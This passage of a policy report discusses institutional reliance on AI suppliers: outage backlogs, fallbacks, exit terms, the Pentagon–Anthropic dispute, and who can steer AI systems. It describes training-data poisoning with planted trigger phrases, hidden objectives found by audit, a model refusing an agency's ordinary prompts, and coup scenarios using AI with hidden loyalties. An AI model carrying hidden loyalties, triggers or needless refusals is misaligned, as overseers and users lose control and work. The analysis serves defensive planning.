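| Everything from one AI supplier | Claude at the Pentagon | Other suppliers' models | An older model from the same supplier |
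| The cloud | AWS, October 2025 | Systems on another cloud or in the office | A second model on the same cloud |
| The office's own computers | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The AI service itself, which staff cannot reach | A model installed on those computers |

A cloud outage may cut an office off from its case files as well as its AI. Staff who could easily decide a case by hand cannot do so without the file. Practising without AI while the records are still available does not prepare an institution for this.

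### How five days become thirty-five

Consider an office that receives 10,000 cases a day and handles all of them with AI. By hand, its staff can handle 4,000. The system becomes unavailable for five working days:

backlog = days of outage × (cases arriving per day − cases handled by hand per day)

5 × (10,000 − 4,000) = 30,000 cases

Once the system is back, the office can handle 11,000 cases a day, which leaves room for 1,000 cases a day from the backlog. Clearing the 30,000-case backlog therefore takes 30 working days, and the office is back to normal 35 working days after the outage began. Each extra day of outage adds six working days of recovery.

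Recovery time depends as much on spare capacity as on the length of the outage. If the office could handle 2,000 extra cases a day, it would clear the backlog in only 15 days. If it has cut its staff so far that it can handle only the 10,000 new cases that arrive each day, the backlog never shrinks. The software might be able to process far more, but staff still have to sign the letters and answer the telephone.

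The backlog lasts for weeks, but nobody waits more than three days for an answer if staff take cases in order of arrival. During the five-day outage, they finish 20,000 cases, the number that arrived in the first two days. A case that arrives at the end of the second day is therefore finished at the end of the fifth, after a wait of three days. Later cases wait slightly less, because the office handles 11,000 a day once the system returns.

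Treating all cases alike may be wrong for urgent ones. If 2,000 of each day's cases are urgent, staff could handle all of those on the day they arrive and still get through 2,000 routine ones. The longest routine wait would then rise from three days to three and three quarters. The backlog would stay the same size but contain only routine cases.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 12 weekdays. An office that depended on it completely, and had only its manual process to fall back on, would have built up a backlog of 72,000 cases and taken 72 working days to clear it. If an older model could have handled 9,000 cases a day from the start, the backlog would have been 12,000 cases and taken 12 working days to clear.

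### Setting the limit and mapping the suppliers

An office should start its preparation by setting the impact tolerance, before it looks at what a fallback costs. Otherwise it will tend to choose a fallback it can afford and then decide that the resulting delay is acceptable. The tolerance should describe what happens to people, such as the longest time a claimant may go without money, rather than how many hours a server may be down. It usually makes sense to set separate limits for urgent and other cases.

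A stricter tolerance requires more backup capacity. To keep the longest wait to two days during a five-day outage, the office above would have to handle 6,000 cases a day without its usual system instead of 4,000. If it did this by hand, it would need 50% more trained people. Managers may also set too loose a tolerance by picking a number the office already meets. They could avoid this by asking claimants or patients how a delay would affect them.

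Next, the office should trace each service to the model and the cloud it runs on. The record should list the product, the exact model version, the company that runs the model, the cloud and region where it runs, and the country whose government could order a suspension.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised firms to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback behaviour. An alias is a label, such as "latest", that the supplier points to its newest model. A program that uses one could have moved to a new model on a Tuesday, without anyone in the office choosing to switch, and stopped working on the Friday. A routing rule sends different requests to different models, so only the requests for an office's hardest cases might fail, and staff might take some time to notice.

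Naming a fixed version prevents these surprises, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, so someone has to test and approve each replacement. The map takes staff time and soon goes out of date. Some suppliers will refuse to say whose model they use. UK supervisors can demand information from designated cloud companies on behalf of the financial sector, but a hospital or benefits office has to ask its suppliers itself.

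The office can check the map by blocking one model in a test copy of its systems and seeing what stops working. If two products fail together, neither can serve as a backup for the other.

### Choosing a fallback

The main choices are manual work, a second model and an open model on the office's own computers. The table applies them to the five-day outage, with invented handling rates and the same 1,000 cases a day of spare capacity afterwards:

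| Fallback | Cases handled per day | Backlog | Days to clear | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 4,000 | 30,000 | 30 | Keeping trained staff | Slow |
| Second supplier's model, ready after one day of manual work | 4,000, then 9,000 | 10,000 | 10 | A second contract and a second set of tests | May share a cloud or a government with the first |
| Open model run locally | 7,000 | 15,000 | 15 | Hardware and specialists | Often less capable |

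Manual work is the only one of these that needs no AI, so it protects against the widest range of failures. But it requires people who still know how to do the work, and skills can fade when a machine does it every day. If half of those people have left and the office can handle only 2,000 cases a day by hand, the backlog grows from 30,000 to 40,000. Staff also need files they can open when the cloud is down, which may mean keeping a recent copy of the urgent ones somewhere else.

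Switching to a second model keeps most of the speed. The cheapest backup is an older model from the same supplier, which would have been enough for many Fable 5 customers but doesn't help if the supplier itself is unavailable. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "It is never a good idea to have one option", as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), plans to keep access to models from several providers. It told parliament that the most advanced models account for only a small proportion of demand, and that capable alternatives already exist for most uses. That is probably right for sorting post or summarising a file, but less so for cybersecurity, which the ministry names as an exception.

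Two suppliers can still become unavailable at the same time. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that while Fable 5 was suspended, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A foreign customer planning to replace one company's newest model with the other's could have lost both. Older models would have been safer backups, because the restrictions applied to new ones.

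A model's connections to data and other software may also be harder to replace than the model itself. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which could not build agents or read an inbox. An office that keeps a second assistant in a browser window, with no link to its case files, may process far fewer than the 9,000 cases a day in the table.

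The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. If an office runs a copy on its own machines, no supplier or government can switch it off remotely. But the office has to buy the machines, secure them and employ people who can run them, and it has no supplier to call when something breaks. If it rents the machines from its usual cloud provider instead, it loses much of its protection against a remote shutdown.

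Choosing an open model is also difficult. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models either. Nolan notes that models from France's Mistral, the EU's most credible contender, lag behind American ones. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost, and would rather see Europe develop smaller, more efficient models. Her argument seems strong for a fallback that an office uses a few days a year, because a model that gets slightly more cases wrong for a week may do less harm than leaving those cases undecided.

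Any standby costs money even in years without an outage. Suppose the second model costs £400,000 a year to keep ready, and the office has a five-day outage once every four years. The office then pays £1.6 million per outage to keep 20,000 cases out of the backlog, or £80 a case. That might be reasonable for emergency benefit payments but wasteful for change-of-address forms. The office could reserve the standby for the services with the strictest tolerances, or have staff do the urgent cases while the second model does the rest.

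### Checking that the fallback still works

A fallback that passed its tests last year may fail today if the cases, the rules or the model have changed. The office should run it on past cases with well-established answers and compare its results with the main system's. A score of 70 from one model may mean something different from a 70 from another, just as the four American health systems needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. The office therefore has to set a new threshold for the fallback before the fallback is needed.

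Speed can hide a drop in quality. If the second model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases instead of 3, then handling 9,000 cases a day for four days produces 720 extra errors. A small test could miss this. In 400 test cases, the expected difference is only 20 errors against 12, which could be due to chance. In 2,000 cases it would be 100 against 60, which is much less likely to be chance. Preparing that many cases takes expert time, and the set becomes outdated as the work changes, so the office should replace part of it every year.

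The main system also needs checking when it comes back. Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that Anthropic admits blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. An office that had tested Fable 5 in June could get some of its answers from a different model in July. Some users also complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse. Such complaints are hard to judge, but an office with its own test cases could check them in an afternoon.

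### Rehearsing

To learn whether staff can find the passwords, and whether anyone has the authority to start the fallback at seven in the morning, the office has to turn the main system off while real work is arriving, because tests on old cases do not show either.

A full day of manual work would leave the office with a backlog of 6,000 cases, which would take six days to clear. Rehearsing with a tenth of the staff would create a smaller backlog. They would receive 1,000 cases and finish 400, and the office could clear the other 600 within a day. Different teams should take turns, since otherwise the same experienced people will do it every time. Urgent cases can stay on the main system until the team has shown it can cope.

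A one-day rehearsal probably overstates how well the office would cope with a real outage. People can work unusually hard for a day, and colleagues who still have the system can help them. By the second week of a real outage, some staff would be exhausted, and calls from claimants asking what had happened would take time away from cases. The office could rehearse for a full week every few years, or at least plan for a lower rate than it measured. It should also hold some rehearsals without access to the cloud, so that staff find out which files they cannot open.

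The office then puts the measured rate into the backlog formula. If staff process 3,000 cases a day in the rehearsal instead of the expected 4,000, a five-day outage would leave 35,000 cases waiting, and the longest wait would rise from three days to three and a half. If that exceeds the tolerance, the office needs more trained staff or a better fallback. It could also loosen the tolerance, but it should explain the change to the people who will have to wait.

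### Writing the exit terms

A fallback covers days or weeks. If the system is never coming back, the office needs a permanent replacement, and it is in a much better position to negotiate the terms of leaving before it signs the contract. The most useful terms are:

- notice before the supplier withdraws or changes a model, with the right to stay on the old version in the meantime
- the return of the office's data, instructions, thresholds and decision records in a format that another supplier can use
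- help with the move at a price agreed in advance
- a limit on charges for moving data out.

A supplier will probably charge more for these terms, and a small office may not get them. A commentator quoted by TechRepublic says transfer charges, incompatible systems and accumulated technical shortcuts make it extremely hard for some UK companies to leave a platform. From 12 January 2027, EU law will ban cloud providers from charging customers to switch, but an office's old instructions may still work poorly on a new model.

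A contract cannot override a government order. Anthropic could not have given its customers 30 days' notice of the June order, whatever it had promised them. A customer might get a refund, but that would not help it decide its cases. Exit terms are most useful when a supplier raises its prices, closes a product or lets its quality slip, and the office has time to leave.

The office should also estimate how long leaving would take, preferably by moving one small service as a trial. Suppose it has 20 services, the trial takes three weeks, and its technical staff can move two services at a time. Moving them all would take 30 weeks, or 210 days, so the office would miss the Pentagon's 180-day deadline by a month even if it started on the first day and nothing went wrong.

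## Who can steer a system, and how to detect it

The Pentagon stopped using Claude over a dispute about who controls it, although the software was working normally. An institution therefore has to find out who can change what its AI system outputs or permits, and whether the institution would notice such a change.

Several parties shape an AI assistant before anyone asks it a question. The developer collects training data, fits the model and tunes it on examples of good and bad answers. The operator adds hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, which the model receives ahead of each user's message. An integrator, a firm that builds somebody else's model into an institution's software, may add its own. Each party can act at different points:

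| Point of control | Who can act there | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone whose text or records it collects | Mostly researchers' experiments |
| Later tuning | The developer, sometimes because a government requires it | DeepSeek |
| Hidden instructions | The operator's staff and integrators | Grok, 2025 |
| Ranking weights | The platform's owner | TikTok's US ranking system, 2026 |
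| Retrieval sources | The search provider, and anyone who publishes pages | The Pravda network |
| Terms of use | The supplier, and governments that buy from it | Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 |

The institution's own administrators belong on the list too, since they set thresholds and can often edit instructions.

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer, and Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but anyone can check this by asking the models similar questions. An office that ran its own copy of DeepSeek's open model would be safe from a remote shutdown, but the copy would still have the political slant from its training.

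### Grok's instructions

In February 2025 Grok, the X chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly ignored sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineering lead, said a rogue employee had instructed it to do this, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. The company reversed the change once users pointed it out.

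At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited Grok's instructions again. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, called the edit unauthorised and a violation of the company's policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit got around xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks on edits and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers.

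xAI investigated itself, so outsiders can't confirm its account. If the account is accurate, more people could steer Grok than xAI had authorised to do so.

xAI made the next change officially in July 2025, adding a line to Grok's published instructions that told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line and apologised, mainly blaming a separate update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

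Users caught all three problems quickly because the answers were so strange. An instruction to prefer one party's figures on unemployment would be much harder to spot. The known cases are therefore probably the clumsy ones, and we can't use them to estimate how often people steer chatbots successfully.

### TikTok's new owners

In 2024 the US Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American operation or face a ban. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could influence what Americans see. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that gives a new joint venture control over content moderation for US users. The venture will also review the app's code and retrain the ranking system on US data, according to Fortune (2026).

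The technology company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15 per cent of TikTok's US operation. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, making it the largest single shareholder. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) notes that it was not fully clear who owns the algorithm. Retail TouchPoints lists seven directors, including TikTok's chief executive and executives from Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX.

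The deal reduces one government's possible influence over TikTok, but someone still has to control how posts are ranked. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump, and some users worried that the new owners would favour the president. Within days of the deal, users complained that posts criticising Trump were getting no views. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre.

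Retraining makes such complaints harder to judge, because a model fitted to different data will rank videos differently even if nobody has a political aim. An outsider could have created test accounts before the transfer, used them to watch a fixed list of videos and saved what TikTok recommended. Repeating this afterwards would show whether political videos had lost more reach than sports or cooking, but not why.

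### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, argued in early 2025 that the sites might be aimed at the software that collects text for AI models.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later tested four chatbots and found that only about 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation, while 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. Most of those references came in answers to narrow questions on which reputable outlets had published little. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots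 were filling gaps in the available information, and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

Both results can be right. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 15 of them on rumours that only the network has covered. If chatbots repeat the rumour in a third of those 15 cases and in none of the other 85, the overall rate is 5 per cent. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was pushing, so its figure measures how chatbots answer that kind of question and is a poor guide to what an ordinary user will see.

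The two explanations call for somewhat different remedies. If the network is exploiting gaps, news organisations can fill them by reporting on the rumours, and search providers can exclude the sites. Neither measure would remove propaganda a model has already learned during training. Both tests are over a year old, and assistants now search differently. A public agency could run its own test on rumours that concern its work, such as false stories about a vaccine.

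### Small amounts of planted data

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The number hardly changed with the model's size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Many people had assumed instead that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, which would be impractical for a model trained on much of the web.

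That behaviour was harmless, and the models were small by today's standards. Nobody has shown publicly that so few documents could make a leading model favour a company or a party. But the usual tests may not detect such an attack. In another 2025 study, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model gave harmful medical answers more often, yet it did as well as uncorrupted models on standard medical benchmarks.

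A scoring model can go wrong in the same way without any hacking. In the imaginary benefits office, the contractor that investigates claims also records which ones contained errors. If it marks doubtful cases as errors, the next model will learn to send the contractor more such cases. The office should have somebody else check a random sample of the contractor's findings before using them as training data.

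### US rules on model "ideology"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking", meaning they give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral", meaning they do not favour dogmas (the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these rules, the supplier pays to remove the model.

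Suppliers can show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications and test results, without handing over the weights. An assessor would want that information under any government, because hidden instructions are an easy way to steer a model.

The government judges neutrality in its own purchases, so an administration might overlook a slant it agrees with and cancel a contract over one it dislikes. Voters can replace the administration, which makes this less like capture than an employee's secret edit. But suppliers often sell the same model to everyone. If a developer retunes its model to keep a federal contract, a hospital or newspaper may get the retuned version without any say. The developer can avoid this by making a separate model for government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

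### The Pentagon's argument with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company three days to agree. It refused, and he designated it a supply chain risk.

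The Pentagon believed that Anthropic, a supplier, was capturing a military system. In a statement reported in KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, it accused the company of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto". His best evidence was a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, according to him, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. If they did propose this, a company executive could have decided whether an operation went ahead. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an armed force needs more certainty than this from a supplier it cannot do without.

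Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits concerned broad types of use, not operational decisions. On this account, Anthropic was a supplier declining to sell its product for some uses. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

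The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not technically enforce the two limits or see how the Pentagon used Claude. It also accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that it could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. Each new version was a separate model that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving. Most offices have much less protection. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, used the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

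Critics think the government was the one seeking improper control. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Seventeen former national security officials have since warned that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for those it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

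The Pentagon had also issued a second designation under a different law, which a federal appeals court upheld by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would add more. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

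On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

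The three views give other buyers different advice:

- If the Pentagon is right, a hospital should treat a supplier's terms of use as a possible route to capture. It should demand the right to every lawful use, or avoid depending on that supplier. But most commercial suppliers restrict some uses, so a buyer who took this literally would have few models to choose from.
- If Anthropic is right, the terms are part of the product's description. The buyer should read them before signing, check who can grant exceptions and how quickly, and keep another supplier for work the terms exclude. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption from the ban because it did not depend on a single supplier for any of its work.
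- If the critics are right, a buyer can't assume that a safeguard it values will survive a dispute between the supplier and a government. A hospital that relies on a model's refusal to identify patients, for example, should write that limit into its own contract and test it after every update.

I think the Pentagon had a legitimate worry about future versions, since a supplier could train new restrictions into a model and testing might miss them. But that worry applies to every supplier, and the court record contains no evidence that Anthropic planned any sabotage. The two limits had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start, and the Pentagon had given the company a top secret facility clearance with those terms in place. The limits became a much bigger problem because Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

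The government was entitled to choose what it bought, but it went well beyond that when Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this.

### Six checks, and what they miss

An institution can't inspect everyone who might steer its AI, but it can make changes easier to notice.

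1. **Fix the model version.** This prevents surprise substitutions but does nothing about a bias already in that version. It also leaves the system prompt, the safety filters and the search index free to change, so the contract should fix as many of those as possible.

2. **Keep a standing set of test questions.** The office asks them before adopting the system, saves the answers and repeats them every month and after every known change. For a scoring model, it uses old claims instead of questions. The set should include matters on which somebody would gain from a slanted answer, such as rival suppliers, contested policies and the institution's own mistakes. Most of it should stay secret, since a supplier that knows the questions can make sure the answers to those don't change.

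3. **Compare suppliers.** The office puts the same questions to models from several developers, preferably in different countries, and has a person investigate where they disagree. This could expose an edit to one product. It would miss a slant that all the models share, because they learned from the same web pages or because their developers all want the same government's business. The odd one out may also be the one that is right.

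4. **Log changes.** The record should cover instructions, thresholds, weights and data sources, with the name of the person who made each change, the reason and who approved it. The software should write it automatically, somewhere that the people making changes cannot edit. A log would reveal who moved the benefits office's threshold from 70 to 65. It would not reveal a change made inside the supplier's company, or show that an approved change had an improper motive.

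5. **Require disclosure of instructions.** Publication lets outsiders test the instructions as well as read them. *The New York Times* did this with Grok in 2025, and found that by July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of a set of political questions and to the left on about a third. But instructions don't account for everything a model does. That same month, users noticed that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question, although nothing in its published instructions told it to. xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should look for its maker's opinion.

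6. **Commission an outside audit.** Auditors need access to more than the finished product. In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, four teams tried to find a hidden objective that the company had deliberately trained into a model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only query the model as a customer would, did not. Few hospitals could obtain such access by themselves, so regulators or groups of buyers would have to negotiate it. Even a thorough audit describes only the version that the auditors examined.

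Gradual change can defeat the standing questions if the office compares each month only with the month before. Suppose an assistant answers 400 questions about contested policies, half of its answers favour one side, and that share rises by 1 percentage point a month. If we treat two rounds of answers as independent samples, chance alone produces differences with a standard error of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.035

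or 3.5 points. The office would normally ignore any difference smaller than about 7 points, so it would never notice a monthly shift of 1. If it always compares with the first round, the expected gap after a year is 12 points, which it would probably notice. It should therefore keep the original answers for as long as it uses the system, even after it has approved several newer versions. Some answers ought to change because the facts or the law have changed, and somebody has to separate those from the rest.

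Behaviour limited to rare cases is harder to find. If it affects a share f of cases, and the office tests n cases chosen at random, then

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a behaviour affects one case in 10,000, a test of 500 cases has about a 5 per cent chance of triggering it. The office would need roughly 30,000 test cases to raise that chance to 95 per cent. At 1,000 claims a week, the behaviour would affect about five real claims a year. If the behaviour appears only when a file contains a particular phrase, random testing may never find it.

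The office should also list the firms, officials and groups that would gain from a wrong decision. It can then write test cases that involve them and change a single detail in each, such as the name of the landlord or the medical supplier, to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Staff can also review real decisions that benefited those parties, without seeing the system's output. This would miss any beneficiary nobody thought of, but it focuses the office's limited testing time on the cases that somebody has a reason to corrupt.

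## Whether dependence can become irreversible

An institution that discovers somebody is steering its AI system can stop using it only if it has another way to do the work. The Pentagon replaced most of its use of Claude with other companies' models in about six months. That is weak evidence about whether an institution could give a task back to people several years after the staff who used to do it had left.

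### What blocks the way back

Dependence is irreversible in practice when an institution that wants to return to its earlier way of working can't do so with the time and money it has. This can happen because it has lost the necessary skills, records, alternative suppliers or budget.

Suppose the benefits office wants its 40 caseworkers back. A newcomer takes a year to train, and each experienced caseworker can train two newcomers at a time while the AI system keeps handling claims. How long the office needs depends on how many experienced people it has left:

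| Experienced caseworkers left | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An office with two experienced caseworkers needs only a year longer to rebuild its staff than an office with ten, but an office with none can't start unless it hires from an office that kept its caseworkers. If every benefits office in the country buys the same system and lets its staff go within the same few years, there will be nobody to hire. The colonoscopy studies followed doctors who had learned to do the procedure without AI, and in thirty years there may be few such doctors left.

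New staff learn from records of old decisions. If the files from the past ten years contain only a score and an outcome, a trainee can't learn from them why a claim was wrong. The office also loses its means of testing the system, because a planted-error test needs closed cases with well-established answers. If the system settled all the recent cases, the test would compare it with its own past outputs. A replacement model trained on those outcomes would learn the old model's mistakes too. The office can avoid these problems cheaply by having people decide a small random sample of cases from scratch every year and write down their reasons.

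A lack of alternative suppliers is most serious for work that people never did, such as rescoring every patient in a hospital every 15 minutes. The hospital can't hand this work back to its nurses, so it needs another model. A replacement for Epic's sepsis model would also have to work with Epic's patient records software.

At £40,000 a year each, the 30 missing caseworkers would also cost the office £2.4 million over the two years it takes to train them, on top of what it pays for the AI system. After that they would cost £1.2 million a year. The ministry will already have spent the original savings on something else, so a minister would have to take the money from another service. This is possible, but one government after another could decline to do it.

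An institution can often repair one of these losses using what it still has. For example, experienced staff can write new records, and a second supplier can keep services running while the institution trains people. Recovery is much harder if it loses everything at once. Recovery also requires someone who has the power to reverse the dependence and wants to do so, and some writers think AI could make that less likely across a whole society.

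### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems can't run without human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has reasons to keep them educated and fairly content even between elections. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence on people may matter more than elections, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

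If AI does the work instead, the government has less financial incentive to invest in its workers. Suppose a government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and household spending and 30 per cent from taxes on company profits. A training programme that raises wages and spending by 10 per cent would increase its revenue by 7 per cent. If AI companies' profits grew until taxes on profits supplied 80 per cent of revenue, the same programme would increase revenue by only 2 per cent. A programme that costs 4 per cent of revenue would pay for itself in the first case but lose money in the second.

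Rulers of states that live on oil revenue, the paper's closest real example, need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still taxes wages and needs people to work.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the economy and to culture. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income, and most people influence what companies produce by spending their wages. People who could no longer sell their labour would lose much of that influence. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities, which limited the harm they did. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas however much they harmed people. AI could also make existing bad incentives worse, for instance by helping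 a company that profits from addictive products to make them more addictive.

One might expect a healthy state to correct an unhealthy economy, or the reverse. The paper argues that these corrections can move the problem elsewhere:

- The state could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.
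- The state could regulate AI-made media to protect the public. But this would give it more power over what the public hears, including about the state.
- Voters could get more direct control over the state. But whoever shapes voters' opinions would then gain power too.

Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to get laws that let them replace even more people with AI. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its user asked.

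In the milder outcome, people remain well off but can't change the direction of their society. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, though they think people can still intervene. They propose measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them.

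Several later papers discuss this argument. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list "enfeeblement", the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI, among the dangers that can arise even if no AI system misbehaves. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a society could lose control gradually while it stays prosperous, but they want separate evidence for each step. This is a fair criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which offers historical parallels and plausible incentives but doesn't measure how fast any society is moving along the path it describes.

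### Coups without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about a faster and more deliberate loss of control in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power illegally have always needed the cooperation of many others, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might need almost no one else's cooperation.

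Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to take power. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which would remain as the government and the army adopted them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Davidson and colleagues think the result might last because a group that took power in any of these ways could use the same systems to keep it.

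They recommend that developers build systems that follow the law and won't help with a coup, let outsiders audit those systems for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving any one person control of a large AI workforce. They also recommend that governments apply similar rules to the systems they use.

These remedies raise the same problem as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A model that carries out every order removes the check that soldiers provided by being able to refuse. Training the model to refuse some orders restores part of that check, but gives control of it to the company that does the training. To address this, a legislature could decide which orders military AI must refuse, and several independent bodies could test whether it refuses them.

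Human staff are also an unreliable check. Officials warned in 2014 that Robodebt's method might be unlawful, but their colleagues ran the scheme for years. But Robodebt was an administrative scheme, and officials may be more likely to refuse an order to fire on a crowd than an order to send debt letters.

### AI as normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread at a similar pace however quickly the models improve, because organisations and laws change slowly and mistakes in risky work have serious consequences.

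They also think control involves much more than a person approving each output. Engineers can limit what a system can access, monitor it, and build in circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. As AI takes over routine tasks, more and more jobs will consist of specifying and supervising what it does.

They favour a policy of resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering quickly. It includes funding defences, keeping technical experts in government and encouraging competition among developers. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, partly because this would create the concentration of power that others fear. They take inequality and the erosion of democracy seriously, but think familiar kinds of policy can address them.

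In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The two sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until far more capable general systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived and spread soon. So part of the disagreement is about what will be built and when, which evidence from today's hospitals and banks can't settle.

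### The cost of waiting

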